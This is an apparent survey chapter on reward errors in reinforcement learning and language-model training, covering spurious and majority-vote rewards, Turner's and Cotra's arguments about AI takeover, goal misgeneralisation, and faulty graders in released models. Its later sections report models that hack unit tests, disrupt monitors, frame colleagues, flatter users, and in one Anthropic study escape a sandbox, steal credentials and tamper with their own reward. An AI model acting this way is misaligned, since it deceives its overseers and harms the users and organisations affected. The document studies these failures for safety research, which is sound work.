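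Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the original paper, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With the higher starting score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 percentage points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. The format reward's final score of 63.2% is no longer an improvement. These comparisons are rough because the test prompts differed, and Chandak and colleagues note that some of the higher scores come from prompts with worked examples.

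The prompt affects how well this model performs. Shao and colleagues found that a prompt of meaningless filler text could improve its answers, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training disappeared when they tested the untrained model without its chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking.

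These explanations can all be partly right. Training might teach the model the expected format, encourage it to write code and help it recall answers, and each of these effects would raise its MATH-500 score. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still favours the clipping explanation but says that large gains from random rewards need not mean the model has become more capable.

### Rewards from a model's own majority vote

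Majority voting can supply rewards without an answer key. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. The labels change as the model learns.

Zuo and colleagues applied the method to benchmark questions without using the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell slightly on GPQA. Llama3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500. When Shao and colleagues ran the method on more models, it consistently helped Qwen models but often did not help other model families.

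Rewards can be mostly right even when most labels are wrong, because when a label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly earns 0. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that 37% of labels and 92% of rewards were right. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives the model its rewards as text instead of changing its weights, reports that 16.6% of labels and 71.7% of rewards were right.

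However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Suppose 8% of responses to a question give the correct answer, 15% share one wrong answer, and the other 77% are scattered among many wrong answers. The shared wrong answer is the most common, so it becomes the label. The scattered 77% are correctly given a reward of 0, but so is every correct response, while every response with the shared wrong answer gets 1. Youden's index is about −0.16, so training on this question makes the shared wrong answer more likely. Giving every response a reward of 0 would be correct 92% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it.

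A model is more likely to learn something useful from questions where the vote is right, because all the rewards for those questions are correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that the reward is reliable only while the right answer leads the vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the sample is too small to identify the most probable answer. If the right answer has a probability of 45% and the most likely wrong answer 40%, a vote of 64 responses picks that wrong answer about a third of the time. With 1,000 responses, this falls to about 4%, but more samples can't help when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

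### Why long runs collapse

Majority voting rewards the answer a model already tends to give. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that all rewards derived from a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers do the same. They sharpen the model's starting preferences, which helps if its confident answers tend to be right. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model.

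In the most extreme collapses under majority-vote rewards, a model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to the parameters that questions share. Reinforcing the answer "7" on one problem can make "7" slightly more likely on others, where it may then win the vote and be reinforced again. If the model always answers "7", every response agrees with the majority and earns a reward of 1. Without shared parameters, training would only make each question's first majority answer nearly certain.

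In an experiment, removing this shared push towards particular answers prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But in a full network, removing it shifted the instability to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered. Larger training sets made collapse worse, which fits He and colleagues' finding that training on small, specialised sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial answers were all wrong.

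### Skills contained in recorded data

Agents that start with no skills can also learn good behaviour from spurious rewards, if the data they learn from is suitable. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try actions for itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in such data with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks, using five algorithms.

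In the hopping-robot task, agents trained on these false rewards often moved better than the policies that had collected the data. They also outperformed agents that imitated the data, and occasionally outperformed agents trained on the true reward. They stayed upright longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues explain the result by pessimism, a common feature of offline algorithms. Because the agent can't test unfamiliar actions, the algorithm treats anything outside the data as bad. Suppose the negated reward is −0.5 per step and γ is 0.99. Staying up forever returns −50. If the algorithm counted a fall as the end of the episode, a fall after ten steps would return only −4.8, so falling would be best. But the data contain nothing after a fall, and Li and colleagues had removed each fall's final step, so the data also don't show that falling ends the episode.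 A pessimistic algorithm might therefore assume a reward of −1 per step after the fall. The same fall would then return about −95, making staying up the better choice.

A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm provably approximately maximises the reward it receives while staying within situations the data cover. If every policy that does this also performs well on the real task, the agent does well even with a false reward. This can happen when an expert collected the data or when failed attempts end early. For example, in one of the hopping data sets, the true score was almost proportional to the length of the attempt.

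The effect weakened when the data had no such bias. In a running task where every recorded attempt lasted 1,000 steps, agents trained with false rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior or agents trained to imitate it. The reward also mattered more when the data came from a mixture of policies, because an agent could stay close to the data and still behave either well or badly. Some algorithms were not pessimistic enough, and one of them, CQL, failed almost completely with false rewards on a walking task.

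In a separate set of object-handling tasks, imitation often did as well or better. Much of what the agents learned therefore came from the data, but the hopping results show that pessimism can sometimes produce a better policy than the one that collected the data.

### Learning games without the score

Curiosity-driven agents start with neither a trained model nor recorded examples of good play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the score. Each agent also had a network that predicted what would happen next, and its reward was the prediction error:

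reward = ‖features of the next screen − predicted features‖²

Familiar events become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent has a reason to seek new ones. In many games, seeking new events leads to progress because dying returns the player to a familiar opening, while surviving leads to new screens. Many of the agents earned high scores, and in *Super Mario Bros.* an agent reached 11 levels.

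These agents learned skills they didn't have at the start, but their reward was not random. It carried information about their experience and, in many games, favoured the same behaviour as the score. In a maze, however, Burda and colleagues placed a television showing random images and let the agent change the channel. The agent could never predict the next image, so it kept getting rewards from the television and took much longer to find the goal.

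### Bringing out a skill or teaching one

Training can bring out an existing skill just by making one available behaviour more common. The reward doesn't have to identify right answers if something else, such as the model's habits or the limits of the data, already favours good behaviour. A different prompt can sometimes bring out the same skill without training. Training with such a reward fails when the favoured behaviour works poorly, as code did for Llama.

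Teaching a new skill requires a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Correct rewards provided this signal in the random-arithmetic experiment, and curiosity often provided it in games. Shao and colleagues saw a similar difference between correct and spurious rewards on MATH-500. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model's reasoning in ordinary language improved. The model continued to rely on code when it was trained with spurious rewards.

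The boundary between new and existing capabilities is not sharp. Qwen could already do single steps of arithmetic, so learning ten-step calculations partly meant combining skills it had. Reinforcement learning can only build on behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. Noisy rewards can also weaken other abilities during training.

Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families and comparing them with random and format rewards. If a method does no better than a random reward, its gains are little evidence that its own reward is good. Testing on questions the model has not seen helps rule out memorized answers, and pass@k helps separate new abilities from greater reliability. But pass@k also counts lucky guesses, and even a single attempt can be right by accident. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B reached the correct answer to one AIME 2025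 question through faulty reasoning.

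## Whether errors in the reward become errors in the agent's goals

A model that invents a program's output because a faulty verifier rewards the word "python" has picked up a bad habit. One argument about the risks of advanced AI goes further. It concludes that a capable agent trained on a flawed reward will pursue the flaw as a goal, even in situations it never met in training. The argument has four steps:

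1. Training selects for policies that earn high reward.
2. The reward is wrong somewhere.
3. A capable agent finds out where.
4. The agent therefore ends up pursuing whatever the error rewards.

In the Fibonacci task, a model that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the tested inputs may have learned simply to memorise test values, to make tests pass by any means, or to get a high score from whoever marks its work. All three earn full reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour when the model can edit the test file or when nobody marks its work.

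### Objections to each step

The first step accurately describes training, but we can't infer from it what the agent learns, because many different goals can earn the same reward on the training tasks.

Few people dispute the second step. Marklund and colleagues note that reward functions are rarely perfect. But a reward function's errors can all lie in situations the agent never meets.

The third step depends on exploration. Suppose each response has a one-in-a-million chance of using a loophole and training samples 256,000 responses. Training then has about a 23% chance of ever rewarding the loophole, however large that reward would be. The theorem on catastrophic outcomes from consequentialist rewards assumes this step, because its agent already knows its environment exactly. In experiments, greater capability has made models more likely to exploit an error in some cases and less likely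 in others, and recent reports are also mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, by the AI company Anthropic (2026), says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, while *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

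Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents generally will not want reward. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and this builds habits of thought into the network. The policy-gradient update fits this description, because the size of the reward acts like a step size and the update does not require the agent to have any concept of reward.

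In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot after it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins while it works, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. A robot that wants the rubbish put away also has a reason not to start pressing the button, since doing so would make it care about the button instead.

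Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, even though it selects for reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet most people want other things.

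This view also explains why a reward error doesn't affect a policy-gradient agent that never encounters it. The agent learns only from what it samples, so if the room never reaches 64 degrees, the thermostat's faulty sensor can't affect what the agent learns. Some algorithms with full knowledge of the environment, however, do spread a large reward in a distant state back to every state that leads there.

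In a 2023 note, Turner restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also withdrew an earlier statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true in general. Turner allows that agents may acquire a weaker, secondary interest in reward, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-focused thinking, because such thinking helps on all of them while each specialised skill helps on only a few. Turner had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

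The argument does little to reduce concern about errors that the agent encounters. If a loophole earns reward every time, repeated updates make the agent more likely to use it, whether one calls the reward a target or a step size. How the agent will behave in other situations remains in dispute.

### When the grader makes predictable mistakes

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) gives a reason to expect reward errors to produce more than isolated habits. If people grade 1,000 answers and hold a false belief that affects 50 of them, a model that always tells the truth earns 950 marks, while one that tells the graders what it predicts they believe earns all 1,000. Predicting the graders would gain nothing if the 50 mistakes were random, so only systematic errors create this incentive.

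Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". It can work even when the graders are sensible, because they may still underrate rare disasters, prefer a quick fix that causes problems later, or reward a model for seeming hard-working or sharing their politics. Cotra's hypothetical model, Alex, learns from human feedback on a wide range of tasks and has read about machine learning and human psychology. It can use this knowledge to work out how people will grade it, much as a student learns a professor's biases.

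The usual remedies include more careful graders, penalties for observed deception and tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Cotra expects these remedies to remove most everyday faults but not the incentive to look good. A penalty after a failed attempt to seize control, for example, could teach the model to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra concludes from this that an AI takeover is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce models that automate science, and companies take only obvious precautions. Cotra adopted the first and third to simplify the analysis, not because they seemed true.

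Turner and Cotra disagree more about what the model is likely to be thinking when it earns a reward than about the mathematics. The robot in Turner's example is thinking about rubbish, whereas Cotra's model, Alex, already understands that people are grading it, so training can strengthen its thoughts about them. Those thoughts would also help across many tasks, which is the exception Turner allows.

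A model can seek reward without valuing it for its own sake. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model could do this because approval is its goal, or because approval keeps training from removing some other goal. Cotra's argument covers both cases.

### Agents that plan with learned values

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) applies a related criticism to agents that learn mainly from their own experience. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton had proposed building rewards for such agents from measurable quantities, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. User feedback would adjust how the reward combines these quantities.

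Byrnes first objects that every reward of this kind has loopholes. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker counts could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Adjusting the reward in response to feedback does not help if every available combination is dangerous. A powerful agent could also pressure the user into giving good feedback.

The second objection would apply even if the reward were correct. An agent that plans ahead usually judges a plan with its learned value function, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. Training fits the value function to past rewards, so its estimate can differ from the actual reward when a plan is unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug, even though taking it would be rewarding, because they have learned values that include not wanting to become addicted. The gap is a problem for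 designers because the reward can correct the value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function.

On this account, the agent's goals don't necessarily contain the reward's errors, and they can contain new ones. Byrnes accepts that the two kinds of error could cancel out but sees no reason to expect that they will.

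Engineers can fix many such faults today by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can foresee the intervention and plan around it. He also thinks current language models are a poor guide to the agents Silver and Sutton describe. Pretraining on human text directly gives a language model human-like behaviour, including kindness, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error would need a reward that makes kindness worthwhile in itself. He bases this argument on how the algorithms work, without experiments on such agents.

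### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Small-scale experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

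When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skill carried over, but its apparent goal was to move right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from failures in which the agent stops acting competently.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a sequence of states and actions, τ:

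p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d)

The first sum is over possible rewards R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second is over fixed policies d that need not pursue anything. In both sums, η is the prior weight given to each possibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour there is, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a reward than if it is following a fixed policy. The definition concerns what the agent appears to pursue, so it doesn't require a goal to be represented anywhere in the network.

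Three other experiments gave similar results:

- **Cheese in a maze.** After training with cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- **Colour or shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

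The last result resembles the problem of rewarding a means as if it were an end, except that here the reward gave nothing for keys. The agent learned to pursue keys because collecting them had reliably led to reward. The colour test is more ambiguous, since nothing in training showed whether the designer cared about colour or shape.

The reward in CoinRun contained no error. The coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent earned 10 points whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Raising the reward to 100 would not separate these two goals, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to head for the end instead of the coin. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed much more variety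 before it stopped relying on location.

An error in the reward and a gap in the training levels thus affect learning in the same way, through the situations the agent meets. Whether right or wrong, a reward has no effect during training if it is in a place the agent never visits. This makes it hard to identify the cause of a failure from behaviour alone. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, answered questions about committing crimes because its goal had generalised wrongly, not because its reward was wrong. The paper also points out that greater capability can make such a failure worse. An agent that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

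An agent may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that, in CoinRun, the network estimating values had learned to favour a location, while the policy had learned to favour a direction.

### How misconduct spreads from reward hacking

Language models are trained on text about cheating and the kind of character that cheats, so rewarding one shortcut might change more than how they handle similar tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

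*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers taught a model about some shortcuts, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the shortcuts worked. The shortcuts included ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and altering the test report to record a pass.

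Models that learned the shortcuts then misbehaved on evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, including one on disrupting a monitor and another on framing a colleague. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Further training on human feedback with chat-like prompts removed the misconduct in chat-like tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

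Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the shortcuts and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. When the models knew the shortcuts only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

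The spread of misconduct was much less consistent. The table shows the Olmo models that knew the shortcuts only from documents:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Misaligned answers in two question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% and 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% and 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% and 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% and 1.5% |

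Most of the increase came from a single test. Some of it may not be due to reward hacking, because the 7-billion-parameter model also misbehaved slightly more when the researchers disabled the shortcuts. The most serious examples came from runs in which the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt. In one of these runs, Olmo 7B framed a colleague 71% of the time, although GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved less after the same training. Golechha and colleagues marked answers more strictly than Anthropic had, to avoid counting confused or garbled ones as misconduct, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

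In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning took place, an effect Anthropic had not found. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which reports preliminary work, found that documents discussing the tendency of Anthropic's Claude models to reward hack could raise or lower reward hacking, even without containing examples of it. A tendency to exploit rewards may therefore come from the documents a model is trained on as well as from a faulty reward.

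### Permitting the shortcut

The Anthropic researchers also changed the training prompt to say that the shortcuts were acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the spread of misconduct by 75% to 90%. The tests of misconduct did not include the permissive prompt, so the reduction carried over to the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

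The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding the model for cheating against instructions then strengthens a tendency to act like someone who breaks rules, whereas using a shortcut that the prompt allows is compatible with being a cooperative assistant. The verifier had the same fault with either prompt, but the effect on the model's wider behaviour was very different, which is difficult to reconcile with any simple form of the four-step argument.

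The replication did not settle whether inoculation prompts work outside the original experiment. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six versions of the prompt. The model learned the shortcuts with all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged them. Misconduct on the monitor and colleague tests was most frequent with inoculation prompts, but there was little misconduct to reduce, and the differences between prompts were unclear.

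Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can also hide misconduct instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the model had written the training answers itself, it gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions under a prompt asking for correct trivia answers, but it gave them 11.6% of the time under the training prompt. That rate was 21.6% when another model had written the answers. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

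These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, with reasoning throughout. Both features reduced the hidden misconduct in at least some of the tests, which may be why the method worked better at Anthropic. But a test that doesn't resemble the training prompt could still miss the misconduct that remains.

### A model that learned to seek reward

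In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a much wider range of reward errors. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 real training environments that they knew it could exploit. They consider the result a plausible example of what training would produce without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

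The model went far beyond the shortcuts it had practised. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks in the same tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent incidents involving released models.

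This is the best evidence so far for the fourth step. Stealing an answer key comes close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser, which is choosing reward without doing the task. The result also fits the exception for training on many different tasks. Golechha and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their weaker results, which is that a model can memorise three shortcuts one by one, but when there are many, a general tendency to seek reward may be simpler to learn. The two experiments differed in too many other ways, including model size, to confirm this.

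The model did not show all the behavior that Cotra predicted. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct, so ordinary alignment tests gave little indication of how it would behave once there was a score to gain.

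## Observed reward errors in real graders and released models

Qi and colleagues chose environments with known faults. To find out how often graders in ordinary use are wrong, auditors compare the graders' scores with those from a more careful check, such as a longer test suite or a human reader.

### Answer checkers that reject right answers

A rule-based checker that compares text marks a response wrong if it ends in 0.5 and the answer key contains 1/2. These checkers seldom accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Huang and colleagues in which at least 99% of the maths answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers.

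Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This percentage also depends on how often the model answers correctly, so it is not the checker's false-negative rate. Most of the checker's mistakes came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

A checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. Another audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. One checker also gave false positives, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would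 produce.

A checker's errors tend to cluster on particular questions. Errors across eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, although Gupta and Joshi note that shared difficulty may explain part of this. A checker that rejects every right response to a question removes that question from GRPO training.

### Errors that differ by language

A checker can also be much stricter in one language than in another. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models 80 maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese and sampled eight responses to each version. They marked the answers once by exact text match and once with a check that first converts digits, units and percentages to a standard form.

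Exact matching never accepted a wrong answer. With Qwen3-8B, it rejected 64.2% of right answers in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. The 95% confidence interval for the Japanese figure is 55% to 73%, so the gap is too large to be chance. But with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, English was the worst-affected language, and exact matching rejected about 34% of right answers in it.

Exact match rejected 308 of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers, 307 of them because the model had put the number in angle brackets, writing <18> instead of 18. The model solved 75% of the Japanese problems but got credit for only 27%. In English, it solved 95% and got credit for 83%. An engineer who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the model was very bad at maths in Japanese.

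When Zhou and colleagues tested the checker on a prepared list of answer formats, its error rate was about 71% in all three languages, so this test alone would have missed the differences between languages. Those differences appeared only with answers that models wrote, because each model formatted answers in its own way in each language.

Despite these errors, GRPO with a rule-based reward raised accuracy on the careful check from 64.7% to 73.5% in a training experiment. The exact match's error rates still differed widely between languages after training. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, the models learned to avoid a format that the verifier rejected.

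### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program should do. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, lowered models' pass@k by up to 28.9%. The short MBPP suites that Zhang used in the leaky-test experiment have the same weakness.

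Graders for larger software tasks can also accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs and grades the fixes with the project's tests. A program that searched repeatedly for loopholes found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. On 18.4% of the tasks, it needed only one attempt. These rates measure how many tasks have a loophole that a deliberate search can find, and a model in training may not find them at the same rate.

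Stricter tests can accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more correct ones. When language models wrote tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Some grading programs work accurately but test the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model must find the rule that sorts examples into two groups. The checker tests only whether each example ends up in the right group. Models trained on such rewards learned to list the examples instead of stating a rule, and one of them did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

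Reward errors can occur even when formal proofs are graded by a proof checker. Lean, one such checker, guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. For example, if the statement contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, so the proof shows nothing about the problem. An audit of five proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings included empty statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

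### Model judges that accept too much

Language models that act as judges can recognise right answers in unfamiliar formats, but they tend to accept wrong ones. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500. The checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index is therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

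Many of the judge's errors are easy to trigger, so they can do more harm than random errors, which at an index of 0.50 would mostly slow training. Zhao and colleagues gave judges responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. When they trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

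Some defences work better than others. Verifiers that output only a score resisted simple tricks that fooled judges that write out a verdict. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

An audit can also go out of date during training. As the model writing the responses got stronger, one judge without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong responses to 83%. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi therefore suspect that tests on fixed sets of responses understate how often a model in training triggers grading errors it can exploit, although nobody has measured this directly.

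### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

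The weighting of the rewards can matter as much as their content. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the user ratings are multiplied by 0.4 and added to the main reward, the candid answer is ahead by 0.2 points. If they are multiplied by 0.6, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. OpenAI's account does not give the actual weights.

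The usual tests before release did not reveal the problem. The model scored well on prepared test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the update also liked it. OpenAI judged their response partly by thumbs-up ratings, so this check probably had the same fault as the reward it was meant to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

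OpenAI noticed the behaviour within two days of the full release. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over behavioural problems, even when its metrics are good. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

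### Goblins in ChatGPT

In a second case, a reward's effects spread beyond the situation in which it applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When user complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check, a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them.

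The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic.

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets. Because the tasks were the same, a difference in subject matter cannot explain the higher scores.

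The model received this reward only when its instructions asked for the Nerdy style. But during training, the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which engineers reused the model's responses as examples for later training. Investigators searching GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics.

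OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### Reasoning that the grader should not have seen

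Anthropic has disclosed a different kind of fault, which let the reward depend on a model's written reasoning. Developers who want to monitor this reasoning usually keep it out of the reward, because a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides its actual plans. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function.

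Redwood, an AI safety organisation, cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on an error that exposed reasoning to grading in models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the topics of the company's August 2026 report, which include further exposure of reasoning to grading and training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

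Unlike the goblins, this error has no obvious symptom. If it did make the reasoning less honest, reading the reasoning would not be a reliable way to detect that.

### Missing comparisons

None of these accounts describes training a released model twice and changing only the reward, which is how an engineer would measure the effect of a reward error. Restoring the old GPT-4o confirms that something in the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every change at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The evidence about goblins is more specific because OpenAI compared scores within tasks, but successive GPT models differed in many ways besides the reward.

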